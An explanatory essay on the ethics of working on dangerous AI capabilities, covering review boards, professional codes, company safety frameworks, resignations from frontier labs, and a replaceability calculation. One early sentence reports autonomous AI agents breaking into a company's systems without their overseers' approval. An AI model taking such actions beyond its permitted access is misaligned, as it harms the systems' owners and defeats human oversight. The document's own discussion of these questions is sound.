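# How machine learning researchers decide whether to work on dangerous AI capabilities

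## The decision a researcher faces, and who could guide it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science concerned with systems that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Nearly all of today's artificial intelligence is built with it. Some of the research gives AI systems abilities that could do great damage, such as breaking into computer networks. People in the field disagree about how serious the danger is and what an individual should do about it. AI researchers are not licensed, and no board or settled professional rule determines which projects they may take on, so much of the decision falls to the researcher.

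The decision tends to come up as an ordinary career or laboratory choice. A doctoral student picks between a project on making models better at long tasks and one on detecting when they deceive. A new graduate weighs an offer from a frontier company (one that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) against a university post with a fraction of the computing power. An engineer who has found a cheaper way to train models must decide whether to publish it. A current employee who has watched the models get better at hacking wonders whether to stay. Some of these choices are easier to undo than others, since the student can change projects next year but the engineer can't take back a method after publishing it.

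### What the terms mean

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more able, rather than safer. A dangerous capability is one that could cause severe harm, either through misuse, when a person directs the system to do damage, or through loss of control, when the system does damage that nobody asked for. Hacking can involve either. Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, describes how autonomous agents from OpenAI broke into the technology company Hugging Face that summer without their human overseers' approval. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets thresholds for two other standard examples, automating AI research and developing new biological and chemical weapons.

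Capabilities research and safety research are easy to distinguish in principle but often hard to separate in practice, because so much of the work is dual use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones warns against sorting such work into good civilian uses and bad military ones. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, Williams-Jones argues that knowledge moves between sectors and people recombine it in ways that are hard to foresee, so a researcher's good intentions reveal little about where the risk will appear.

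Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training technique, is one example. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. Engineers train a second model to predict those marks, then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. Safety researchers developed the method because nobody could write "do what people want" as a formula, and comparing answers is much easier. But a model that does what people want is also far more useful. When Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the technique to language models in 2022, human raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model over a hundred times its size that had not been. The work was both safety and capabilities research, and anyone who improves the method today advances both. Much the same is true of tests for dangerous capabilities. A company can use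 a good test of hacking skill to find out whether its model is dangerous, but anyone who wants a model that is better at hacking can train it against the same test.

A researcher who asks whether to do such work is asking about its net harm, meaning the harm it causes minus the good it does, compared with what would have happened without it. The answer depends heavily on that comparison. If a rival group would have published the same training method a month later, the researcher who publishes it today is responsible for roughly a month of its consequences, good and bad. If nobody else was close, the researcher is responsible for much more. People can observe at most one of the two outcomes being compared, so they have to guess the other, and people with the same facts can guess very differently.

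### Research ethics boards

The institutional review board, a committee that vets studies on people, is the body at American universities that looks most like an authority on research ethics. Under the Common Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2017), a board can demand changes to a study, reject it, or suspend it after it starts, and university officials may not approve a study that the board has not approved.

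Most AI research never comes before such a board. The Common Rule covers research on human subjects, meaning living people whom an investigator studies by interacting with them or by using their identifiable private information or biological samples. A team that trains a model to find flaws in software has no human subjects. The rule also applies only to research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so it usually doesn't cover a company spending its own money on its own models.

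Even when a project does come before a board, the board won't answer the researcher's question of whether the findings could help somebody build a more dangerous model. Suppose a team gives volunteers an AI model and measures how much it helps them plan a difficult laboratory procedure. The board will ask whether the volunteers gave informed consent and whether their data are secure. But federal regulators have told boards that, in judging risk, they should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The regulators' example of such an effect is a change in public policy. This instruction was still in the June 2026 text of the Code of Federal Regulations.

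SACHRP, a federal advisory committee on human research protections, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that boards also identify and reduce risks to living people who are not subjects of a study but may be harmed by it. This is only a recommendation, and it leaves in place the regulation's exclusion of long-range effects. Some conferences and universities have tried to fill the gap with their own impact statements and review panels.

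### The profession's code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international computing society with about 100,000 members, adopted the current version of its code of ethics in June 2018. ACM (2018) asks computing professionals to avoid harm, to report signs of risk, and to consider whistleblowing if their leaders do nothing. It also calls for "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning systems. Under the code, a system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict needs frequent reassessment, "or it should not be deployed". Where misuse is predictable, the code says the best option may be not to build the system.

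Read as an answer to the doctoral student or the engineer, the code runs out quickly. It contains no method for weighing a likely benefit against an unlikely catastrophe, and nothing on what follows if a competitor would build the same system anyway. Its drafters were open about this, writing that the code "is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems". On whether to accept an assignment, they handed the question back: the professional's own ethical judgement "should be the final guide". (Whether reading the code changes what people decide is a separate question, which researchers have put to experiment.)

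ACM enforces its code lightly. Under a 2022 version of its procedures, it hears complaints against members only, and its heaviest penalties are expulsion and a ban on publishing in its journals and proceedings. A publishing ban could hurt an academic but would hardly affect an engineer at a company that keeps its results secret. In early 2023 ACM said it received five to ten complaints under the code a year. Two to five of these were within scope and had enough evidence to investigate, or about one a year for every 20,000 to 50,000 members. Because ACM handles complaints confidentially, outsiders cannot tell whether any of them concerned dangerous AI research.

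Wolf and Flick (2024), who both helped to draft the code, estimate in *On the Ethics of Misapplying a Code of Ethics* that ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, the other large international body, together represent no more than half a million computing professionals worldwide. Both codes address individual members, so neither applies to a company. Wolf and Flick also doubt that either society could easily take on large technology firms even if it wanted to, because investigators would need employees to speak without fear of retaliation, and these firms help pay for the societies' conferences.

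Guidance written specifically for AI researchers has existed for years, but it leaves the hardest choices to them. In *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, Dent (2018) listed questions to ask about a system's data, safeguards and accuracy, and about how many people it could hurt. These are sensible questions for someone building a tool to screen job applicants, but on "smart weapons", Dent told readers they could decide for themselves whether they were comfortable.

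### Company frameworks and AI law

Inside a frontier company, the most specific guidance comes from the employer. Since 2023, the leading companies have published safety frameworks in which they name dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them, and describe the precautions they will take as models approach those thresholds. Anthropic (2023) calls its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, "voluntary". These frameworks are much more usable for an employee than a professional code, because they deal with particular models and risks.

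The weakness is that the employer writes the framework and can rewrite it. Anthropic brought three versions into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, and its August risk report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes. There can be good reasons for revisions, since evidence about models changes by the month and a threshold fixed in 2023 might now be useless. But a researcher cannot use a document that the company amends as an outside standard for judging the company. Anthropic also has a policy under which staff can report breaches of the framework without retaliation, but this is much less help to an employee who thinks the rules allow too much than to one who thinks the company has broken them.

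Companies can also act faster than any professional body or legislature. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company made that decision, and it concerned release, so it did not resolve the doubts of a researcher there who questioned whether anyone should be building the next model.

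Lawmakers have mostly addressed companies. The European Union's AI Act puts its duties on "providers", meaning roughly whoever develops a system or model and places it on the market under their own name, so an employee who designs a training run is not a provider. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine them. The Act also generally exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, which is when a researcher makes most of the choices at issue here. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and it protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. By October 2026, the heads of AI firms had also signed what Gosier calls a "self-policing agreement" with the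 White House. These measures may give a researcher an employer with legal duties and, in some places, a protected way to report dangers, but they leave the researcher to decide whether to take the job.

### The comparison with medicine

A doctor needs a licence to practise, and the body that grants it can take it away. Wolf and Flick point out that computing has no licence and no board to which an ordinary citizen can bring a claim of malpractice. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2025) proposes requiring a licence for anyone who builds commercial AI products. Engineers would need standardised training and proof of competence, and would have to follow binding technical and ethical standards. Those who fell below a minimum standard of care could lose their livelihood.

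Licensing would allow for punishment, but Sharma told Gosier that it would also let engineers dissent from an order without having to resign. At present, an engineer whose manager wants to skip a safety test can comply, argue or quit, and the manager can replace an engineer who quits with somebody more obliging. Under a licensing system, the licence's rules would bind the replacement too, so the refusal would put some pressure on the manager.

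A licence may not settle the choices described above. Sharma's scheme applies to commercial products, and a published training method may not count as one. A disciplinary body also needs a standard of care to apply. Medicine has developed one for treating patients, but AI researchers have not agreed on when it is acceptable to make a model more capable. Sharma does not expect a quick solution either, because in her account professions grow out of practitioners meeting and sharing what they know.

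A researcher with doubts has some guidance from rules on the treatment of human subjects, a professional duty to report risks and an employer's thresholds, as well as some legal protection for speaking up. But no one has recognised authority to say whether a given piece of work should go ahead.

### Four answers and the questions that divide them

Researchers have given four main answers to the question of whether to work on dangerous AI capabilities. Some refuse the work or leave their employer because they will not contribute to something they expect to do serious harm. Others stay because of replaceability, the share of a person's contribution that someone else would supply if that person did not. They argue that if the work will happen anyway, leaving achieves little and may result in a less careful person doing it. A third group continues because they believe the work does more good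 than harm. A fourth group thinks a public authority should make the decision instead of researchers or companies, a view behind the appeal in Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). People combine these answers, and someone can call for a regulator while still training models.

Much of the disagreement is about how harmful the work is, whose judgement a researcher follows, and whether refusing changes anything. A person who thinks catastrophe very unlikely has little reason to resign. Researchers may also defer, sometimes without noticing, by letting the judgement of an employer, colleagues or the state replace their own. The argument from replaceability, which holds that someone else would do the work anyway, depends on whether refusing makes a difference.

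Lev and Keren (2025), in *Addressing the risks of dual use research*, argue that scientists who weigh the risks and benefits of their own studies are prone to error because of bias and limited knowledge. They conclude that scientists should share the responsibility with others who can make a less biased and more complete assessment. They reject the usual argument for leaving the decision to scientists, which is that scientists know their own work best.

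## The case for refusing the work or leaving

A researcher who concludes that their work is too dangerous can stop doing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that a person helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue, and that those who stop should ideally tell everyone else to stop too. The blogger Alexander (2026), who opposes this position, named it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", in *Against SURA*.

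People have different reasons for refusing the work or leaving. Some think it is wrong to take part in something seriously wrong, whatever anyone else does. Others distrust their own judgement while they stay, because people tend to believe what lets them continue. Still others expect to do more good outside, by warning the public or checking the companies' work. A researcher might accept one of these arguments and reject the rest, and the arguments lead to different conclusions about who should leave and what they should do next.

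### Taking part in a grave wrong

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic example in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. Anyone who counts only consequences will tell George to take the job. Williams thought this missed the special responsibility each of us has for our own actions, as opposed to other people's.

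A rough calculation shows how much the two ways of thinking can differ. Suppose there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will kill all eight billion people, and that ten thousand people do the work that leads to it. Divided equally among them, the expected toll is 80,000 deaths each. But suppose a company can replace anyone who quits with someone equally good within a month. One resignation then hardly changes the expected toll, so the researcher's net harm is close to zero. On the complicity view, the researcher has still helped to do something dreadful, just as a getaway driver is complicit in a robbery even if the gang had another driver available.

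George knows what the weapons are for, whereas an AI researcher is taking a chance with other people's lives, usually in the hope of some large benefit. People impose small risks on each other whenever they drive, so the argument needs some account of how much risk is too much. Mowshowitz's heading "Building a Thing That Might Kill Everyone is Deontologically Evil" means that the act is wrong in itself, even if the outcome is good. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Taken literally, that rules out too much, because leaving the work to less careful people also carries some risk of catastrophe.

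A more usable version of the argument rests on consent. The people who would die have not agreed to the gamble and have no way to opt out. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints a post in which Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, comes close to this argument. Coxon called entering the final stretch of the race a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", the office chat program. People can still disagree about the odds, and someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a million will see little need for consent.

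Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a popular program for detecting objects in images, wrote on Twitter on 20 February 2020 that he had stopped computer vision research because of the impact he had already seen it have. He had loved the work, but the military applications and privacy concerns "eventually became impossible to ...", as quoted in The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*. According to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020), he made the remark in a discussion of a new rule at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which asked authors to add a section on the broader impact of their work.

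Accounts of Redmon's decision to stop computer vision research differ on when he announced it and what he was criticising. *Import AI 201* (Clark, 2020) dates the announcement to 2019. His tweet is from 2020, but he wrote it in the past tense and may well have stopped earlier. *Code No Evil*, a news item, quotes him as saying that computer vision as a whole has "almost no upside and enormous downside risk". *Four short links* (2020) gives a longer quotation, in which that judgement follows a sentence about facial recognition papers, a much narrower target.

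Other developers took YOLO over, and Clark was reporting on a new version of it by June 2020. Redmon's decision to stop therefore did not halt the technology, but it did end his own part in those uses. He did not give up the technique for good. He now works on machine learning for the environment at the research institute Ai2, and in 2026 the computer vision conference CVPR published his model for analysing observations of the Earth. His objection seems to have been to particular uses and the people behind them.

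Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project, the best-known refusal in science, fits the complicity argument less well than its reputation suggests. Rotblat, a physicist, left the project, which built the first atomic bombs, at the end of 1944. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave it on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not get a bomb. But Rotblat had joined because of the consequences he expected. He told an interviewer for the National Security Archive that he thought in 1939 that if Hitler could get the bomb, only the threat of retaliation in kind would stop him from using it.

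*Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985) describes two things that undid Rotblat's reason for working on the bomb. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then allies who were dying in their thousands on the Eastern Front. By the end of the year it was evident that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb, so he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He never claimed that building such a weapon is always wrong. Forty years later he wrote that, because he was not an absolute pacifist, he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently if the situation arose again.

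He did have a reason specific enough that he could tell when it no longer applied. Many people join a frontier company because they fear that somebody less careful will develop advanced AI first. Before they start, they could ask what evidence would convince them that this was no longer true, or no longer a good enough reason.

### What staying does to judgement

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined mainly because they feared a German bomb, and he wanted to know why they stayed once that fear was gone. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others wanted to put off the debate until the war was over, because they accepted that the bomb might save many American lives by ending the fighting with Japan. Still others agreed that the project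 should have stopped but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers.

Rotblat wrote that all of these people belonged to a minority with a social conscience. Most of the scientists, he said, had no such qualms and were happy to let others decide how the results were used. This is a clear case of deferral, and it resembles what the psychologist Albert Bandura later called moral disengagement, the ways people stop applying their own moral standards to what they do.

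Rotblat based his list on conversations rather than a survey, some held before he announced that he was leaving and some long afterwards, and he had made the opposite choice himself. One of the reasons on it, the hope of shortening a war, is a serious moral reason and doesn't look like self-deception. But the scientists who stayed for that reason and those who stayed out of curiosity had all put off the question until the bomb existed, when a scientist's refusal would make very little difference.

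He was just as critical of himself. The Independent quotes him as saying that his first reflex on seeing that a bomb might be possible was "to put the whole thing out of my mind". He later said that the deterrence argument had enabled him to "still my conscience" and begin work. That argument may have been sound, but a bad one would have eased his conscience just as well.

On 8 October 2026, the newsletter *Transformer* published a letter from Bengio to the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work. For years, he writes, he played down the arguments of colleagues who thought they were building something unsafe, because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" to keep doing work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would find the fixes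 in time. He could no longer believe this after the release of ChatGPT, because systems that nobody knew how to control were much further along than he had assumed. He now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened sooner.

Bengio's account is better evidence than most because he is admitting something unflattering about himself, but it is still one man's memory of his own motives. It is also awkward to use as advice for current staff. He was a professor for most of those years, so the pull he describes came from love of the subject, and quitting a company doesn't remove that.

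Companies add their own pressures. *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026) quotes Coxon describing an atmosphere of "almost resignation" among his colleagues (Bengio's letter repeats the passage). He said they had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible, even if they saw a decent chance of the whole thing spiralling out of control. In an interview with Mills (2026) for *Scoop*, Coxon also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pushing ahead.

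Rivalry makes it very comfortable for AI developers to believe that they should be the ones to build powerful AI first. In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that many leaders of the big laboratories shared his concerns, but that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic believed they had to stay at the frontier to do anything positive with AI. By October he was writing that each American company thinks it must get there first because it alone would deploy the technology morally, though at most one of them can be right. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes an openly nationalistic technology entrepreneur and thoughtful people worried about safety who all reason that powerful AI is dangerous and that they should build it first because they are the good guys. Buterin, who claims only medium confidence in his own view, thinks the two plans would have practically the same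 effect despite their very different tone.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, gave a more personal version of the argument from judgement when he left in February 2026. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) prints his farewell letter in full. Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and in the organisation, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He wanted to contribute in a way that felt fully in keeping with his integrity, which for him meant leaving, perhaps to study poetry.

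His letter names no decision that went wrong and accuses nobody of breaking a rule. It is good evidence that someone in charge of safety research felt a pull away from his own standards, and almost no evidence of how strong the pull was or what it changed. (Press reports disagree about the date. The letter gives 9 February as his last day, and NDTV has him posting it on that Monday, while CNN puts the post on the Tuesday. Anthropic also told CNN that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards.)

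A researcher may want to believe the work is worthwhile and still be right. People who resign have a stake in their beliefs too, since they don't want to think they gave up a salary for nothing. The testimony is also skewed, because researchers who stayed and judged the matter well have little reason to publish a confession. The argument therefore gives researchers more reason to distrust their own judgment than to resign. They could act on that distrust by asking outsiders to assess the work, as Lev and Keren recommend, or by deciding in advance what would make them leave.

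### Leaving in order to warn

Rotblat's resignation had no public effect at the time. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that he keep his reasons to himself, and Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. His influence came afterwards. He moved his research into medical physics, helped to set up an association of British atomic scientists and a travelling exhibition on nuclear energy, and went on to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists met to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. In 1995 he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize. His later career is a good example of what a person can do after leaving.

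Coxon, by contrast, used his resignation as the warning. He posted it on X late on Tuesday 8 September 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026). He said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that executives and senior researchers who were careful to sound sensible in the press expressed fear in private. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic had, but believed no one else would act responsibly and so felt they must do it themselves. He asked researchers at the laboratories whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions.

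Mills counted over 115 million views by the next day. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, and attributes the difference to reach and political timing more than to the argument.

Some doubts about Coxon concern how much he could have seen. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press wire story, had a headline that credited him with three years at Anthropic. His post says he spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic together, working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Only four months of that were at Anthropic. He told Mills that employees' shares vest after six months, so he left with no equity in Anthropic, although he still had some in OpenAI.

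Four months is a short time to learn how a company makes its decisions, and Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He warned instead about the future, saying that under pressure to race, "you have to cut corners". His resignation is therefore weak evidence of misconduct at Anthropic. It is better evidence of what people inside believe, because three years at two companies is enough time to hear colleagues talk. Joe Benton, who had worked on Anthropic's safety team, similarly wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that many of his former colleagues are terrified by the risks of the systems they are building.

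Forlini (2026) complained instead that Coxon never said what the public should do. This is partly fair. Coxon's post suggested agreements among American companies to control the pace of development, and perhaps a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, but these are steps for companies and governments, and an ordinary reader would have found little to act on.

Vagueness is a more serious problem in Mrinank Sharma's case. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* doubted that employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns" and then disappear would slow AI development. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, arguing that advertising would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules. Her worry was smaller, but outsiders can check over the next few years whether she was right.

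Employees can warn of danger without resigning. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). But people who resign give something up, which makes their warning harder to dismiss as marketing, and they have one less reason to soften it. Coxon made this point when he said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

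### Leaving in order to check

Benton left before Coxon but explained himself later. He wrote on 11 September that he had left two weeks earlier and that Coxon's post had prompted him to say more. He was about to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses how dangerous AI companies' systems are.

Benton thinks that just holding AI progress at its current pace, instead of the much faster one the companies want, could be a win. He is optimistic about the technical means but thinks legal protection and political will are missing. Companies that agreed to hold back together might face antitrust claims. He doubts that political will can form while outsiders can't see what is happening, because a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He concludes that somebody has to examine the companies from outside and show that independent checks are possible.

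This case is more modest than Coxon's and in some ways stronger, because it doesn't depend on going viral and it applies an insider's skills to the same problem. A practical weakness is that an evaluator without legal powers sees only what the companies agree to show, so someone who moves from a safety team to an outside body may lose access to what they wanted to check. Benton's demands seem to take this into account. He wants companies to disclose how fast capabilities are improving, report serious incidents and near misses under stricter rules, and submit to independent assessment against minimum standards.

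His reason for leaving also depends on his belief that he can check Anthropic better from outside, whereas an objection to complicity would not. If he came to think he could check the company better from within, he would have the same reason to return.

### Who should go

Alexander presents SURA as a demand that safety-minded employees quit, whatever their role. Bengio's letter comes close to that, since he asks those who "truly prioritize safety" to leave. He says he does not judge anyone who stays, and he concedes there are "real reasons to continue", above all that staff have far more information and resources than the public for bringing about change. But he thinks safety efforts inside the companies are not slowing the race enough, partly because they can conflict with the goal of releasing the next model. He rejects the argument that America must beat China, and he doubts that enough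 regulation will arrive in time.

Bengio also offers researchers who leave somewhere to go. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design, had that month received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, and he writes that it and similar organizations lack time and people. He therefore has an interest in whether researchers leave, which he is open about. A larger weakness in his argument is that access to information and computing power, if it is a real reason to stay, is outweighed only where a safety researcher achieves little with it, which will be true of only some jobs.

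The complicity argument applies most strongly to people like Coxon. Pretraining research makes models more able, and a pretraining researcher who expects those models to cause a disaster can hardly claim that the work serves some other purpose. The argument applies much less to someone who builds defences against bioterrorism, as Mrinank Sharma did. Dual-use work falls in between. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, makes a model both better behaved and easier to sell. A researcher doing such work might ask whether the company would still want it if it stopped training larger models. If the main effect is to get the next model released sooner, calling the work safety research does little to weaken the complicity argument.

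The argument that a job can distort a researcher's judgement applies to safety staff too. A salary and like-minded colleagues influence their judgement as much as anyone's, and perhaps more, because they have a ready justification for staying.

Researchers could address some of these concerns without resigning. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a company unilaterally stop its capabilities research and move the staff to product work or to alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Training would resume if others did not follow. An individual can attempt a small version of this by turning down a capabilities project and asking for a transfer. This removes most of the complicity, but the employer can still influence the researcher's judgement, and the researcher is no freer to speak in public.

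### If the careful people leave first

Suppose a team of twenty includes five people who would object if a manager proposed skipping a safety test. Those five are also the most likely to resign over the danger of the work. If they do, and the company replaces them with people who are keen to join, the next manager who wants to skip a test may hear no objection. Benton describes safety researchers who feel caught between being replaced by less conscientious people and possibly taking part in enormous harm. In 2020, some of Redmon's peers similarly complained that he was exactly the person who should continue.

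Alexander's main objection is that a campaign to empty the alignment teams at leading companies would damage the fallback he wants in case nobody can secure a global pause, which he would prefer. In the fallback, the companies that take safety seriously build up a lead over those that don't, then stop and use it, whether it is two months or six, for alignment research with the most advanced systems available. They release a superintelligent system only at the last moment before a reckless rival would overtake them. Alexander admits this is dangerous. It also requires good alignment teams at the leading companies, and he thinks emptying them would improve the chance of a global pause only slightly, if at all.

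Opponents reply that the fallback helps cause the emergency it is meant for. Careful companies gain their lead by advancing capabilities quickly, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. Mowshowitz makes this argument, and Buterin similarly complains that the plan amounts to acceleration by people who trust themselves.

How much is lost when a careful person leaves also depends on whether they acted on their concerns. If Coxon's description is accurate, many worried employees stay quiet, and a worried employee who never objects restrains a company no more than an unworried one. Someone who has insisted on a test or held up a release has a much stronger reason to stay, at least until the company stops listening to them.

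## The case for staying because someone else would do the work

In the spring of 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, left Google and began to warn about the technology. He told The New York Times (2023) that part of him regretted his life's work and he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Fortune (2023) reported that in the same interview he said it was hard to see how anyone could keep bad actors from using AI for bad things.

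People disagree about whether Hinton is entitled to the excuse that someone else would have done the work. A commenter on the forum post *geoff hinton quits google* called him one of the few people who definitely can't use it, and he kept working on neural networks through long periods when most of the field had given up on them. But several people had independently worked out backpropagation, the training method he helped make famous in 1986. Perhaps the field would have reached the same place some years later without him, though that delay might have mattered a great deal if people had used it to learn how to make AI safe.

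Hinton was talking about his past work, but researchers who are still building AI can make the same argument about their future work. Many people wanted to hear it in September 2026. In the thread announcing his resignation from Anthropic, Coxon raised a question people often ask about AI developers: "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?" Two of his colleagues then said publicly that they did believe it, and both stayed at Anthropic.

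One was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He considered the current risks low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026). The other was Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team. Speaking for himself, Marks wrote that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

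Neither Marks nor Hubinger gave his own reason for staying in these statements. Marks was explaining how companies behave. The closest Hubinger came was in an earlier forum comment, where he said he thought Anthropic was "very good" and told readers to bear in mind that he worked there. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) quotes their boss, Dario Amodei, as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and notes that Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

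*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is the best source for a full defence. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, was leaving a grantmaker to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. He gives AI a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He thinks nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the medical and economic benefits don't currently justify the risk. In his view, the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence appeal to "the possibility that someone else will develop it anyways instead". He adds that people can abuse this argument, for instance when they mostly want to be involved.

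### Three different claims

"Someone else would do it" can mean that a researcher's leaving would change nothing, that a worse person would replace them, or that a careful company has to be at the frontier to influence the others. People switch between these claims in conversation, but each needs different evidence. The first isn't really a reason to stay, because it implies that staying changes nothing either.

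Researchers who believe that leaving would change nothing, because someone else would do the same work, can feel easier about keeping the job, but they can't also claim that their staying benefits the world. This is especially awkward for safety researchers. If the company could replace one next month with somebody equally good, the replacement would do the same good as well as the same harm.

The prospect of a worse replacement does give researchers a reason to stay. In Bernard Williams's example, a keener man would take the weapons job if the chemist George refused it, and some of Benton's former colleagues had a similar worry. But whether the replacement would be worse depends on who the company attracts. A company that attracts reckless applicants may well replace a careful researcher with a careless one. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before resigning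 in 2026, believes the company selects for altruistic employees. If he is right, a careful person who leaves Anthropic is more likely than most to have a careful successor.

A responsible company may have more influence at the frontier even if a particular employee adds almost nothing. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says such a company would be better placed to set an example on safety practices, study the most advanced models, and warn others credibly when it finds a danger. But the guide also says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason for taking a job there. The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* says one extra researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much, and warns that a company may forbid staff to take important alignment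 findings elsewhere.

### Working out the difference a researcher makes

A little algebra makes clear what someone making these claims has to show. Let b be the good a researcher's work adds and h the harm it adds, both measured in the same unit and compared with nobody doing the job. Let r_b be the share of the good that a replacement would produce, and r_h the share of the harm.

If the researcher stays, the result is b − h. If the researcher leaves, the replacement produces r_b × b of good and r_h × h of harm. Subtracting the second result from the first gives the net effect of staying:

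b(1 − r_b) − h(1 − r_h)

A positive answer means the world is better off if the researcher stays. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real job. In each case the work does 2 units of good and 5 of harm, so staying would do net harm if nobody else would take the job.

| Case | r_b | r_h | Good lost by leaving | Harm avoided by leaving | Net effect of staying |
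|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good hard to replace, harm easy to replace | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.5 | +1.1 |
| Good hard to replace, harm only partly replaced | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Good and harm both easy to replace | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The top row might describe an engineer who helps to train larger models and also insists on safety tests that colleagues would skip. If the engineer left, the company could easily hire a replacement who would provide 90% of the speed-up but rarely object to anything. Staying is therefore better than leaving, even though the engineer's work does far more harm than good.

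In the middle row the engineer is more talented, and a replacement would manage only 60% of the speed-up, so leaving is now better. If the harm comes from making models more capable sooner, a more talented engineer does more harm by staying, even though we usually think of the best people as the ones a careful company most needs.

The bottom row describes someone who says that leaving changes nothing. This is nearly true because the net effect is small, but the effect is still negative. When the two shares are equal, the formula reduces to (1 − r)(b − h), where r is the share they have in common. Increasing r moves the result closer to zero but never changes its sign. So replaceability can turn harmful work into good work only if the good is harder to replace than the harm.

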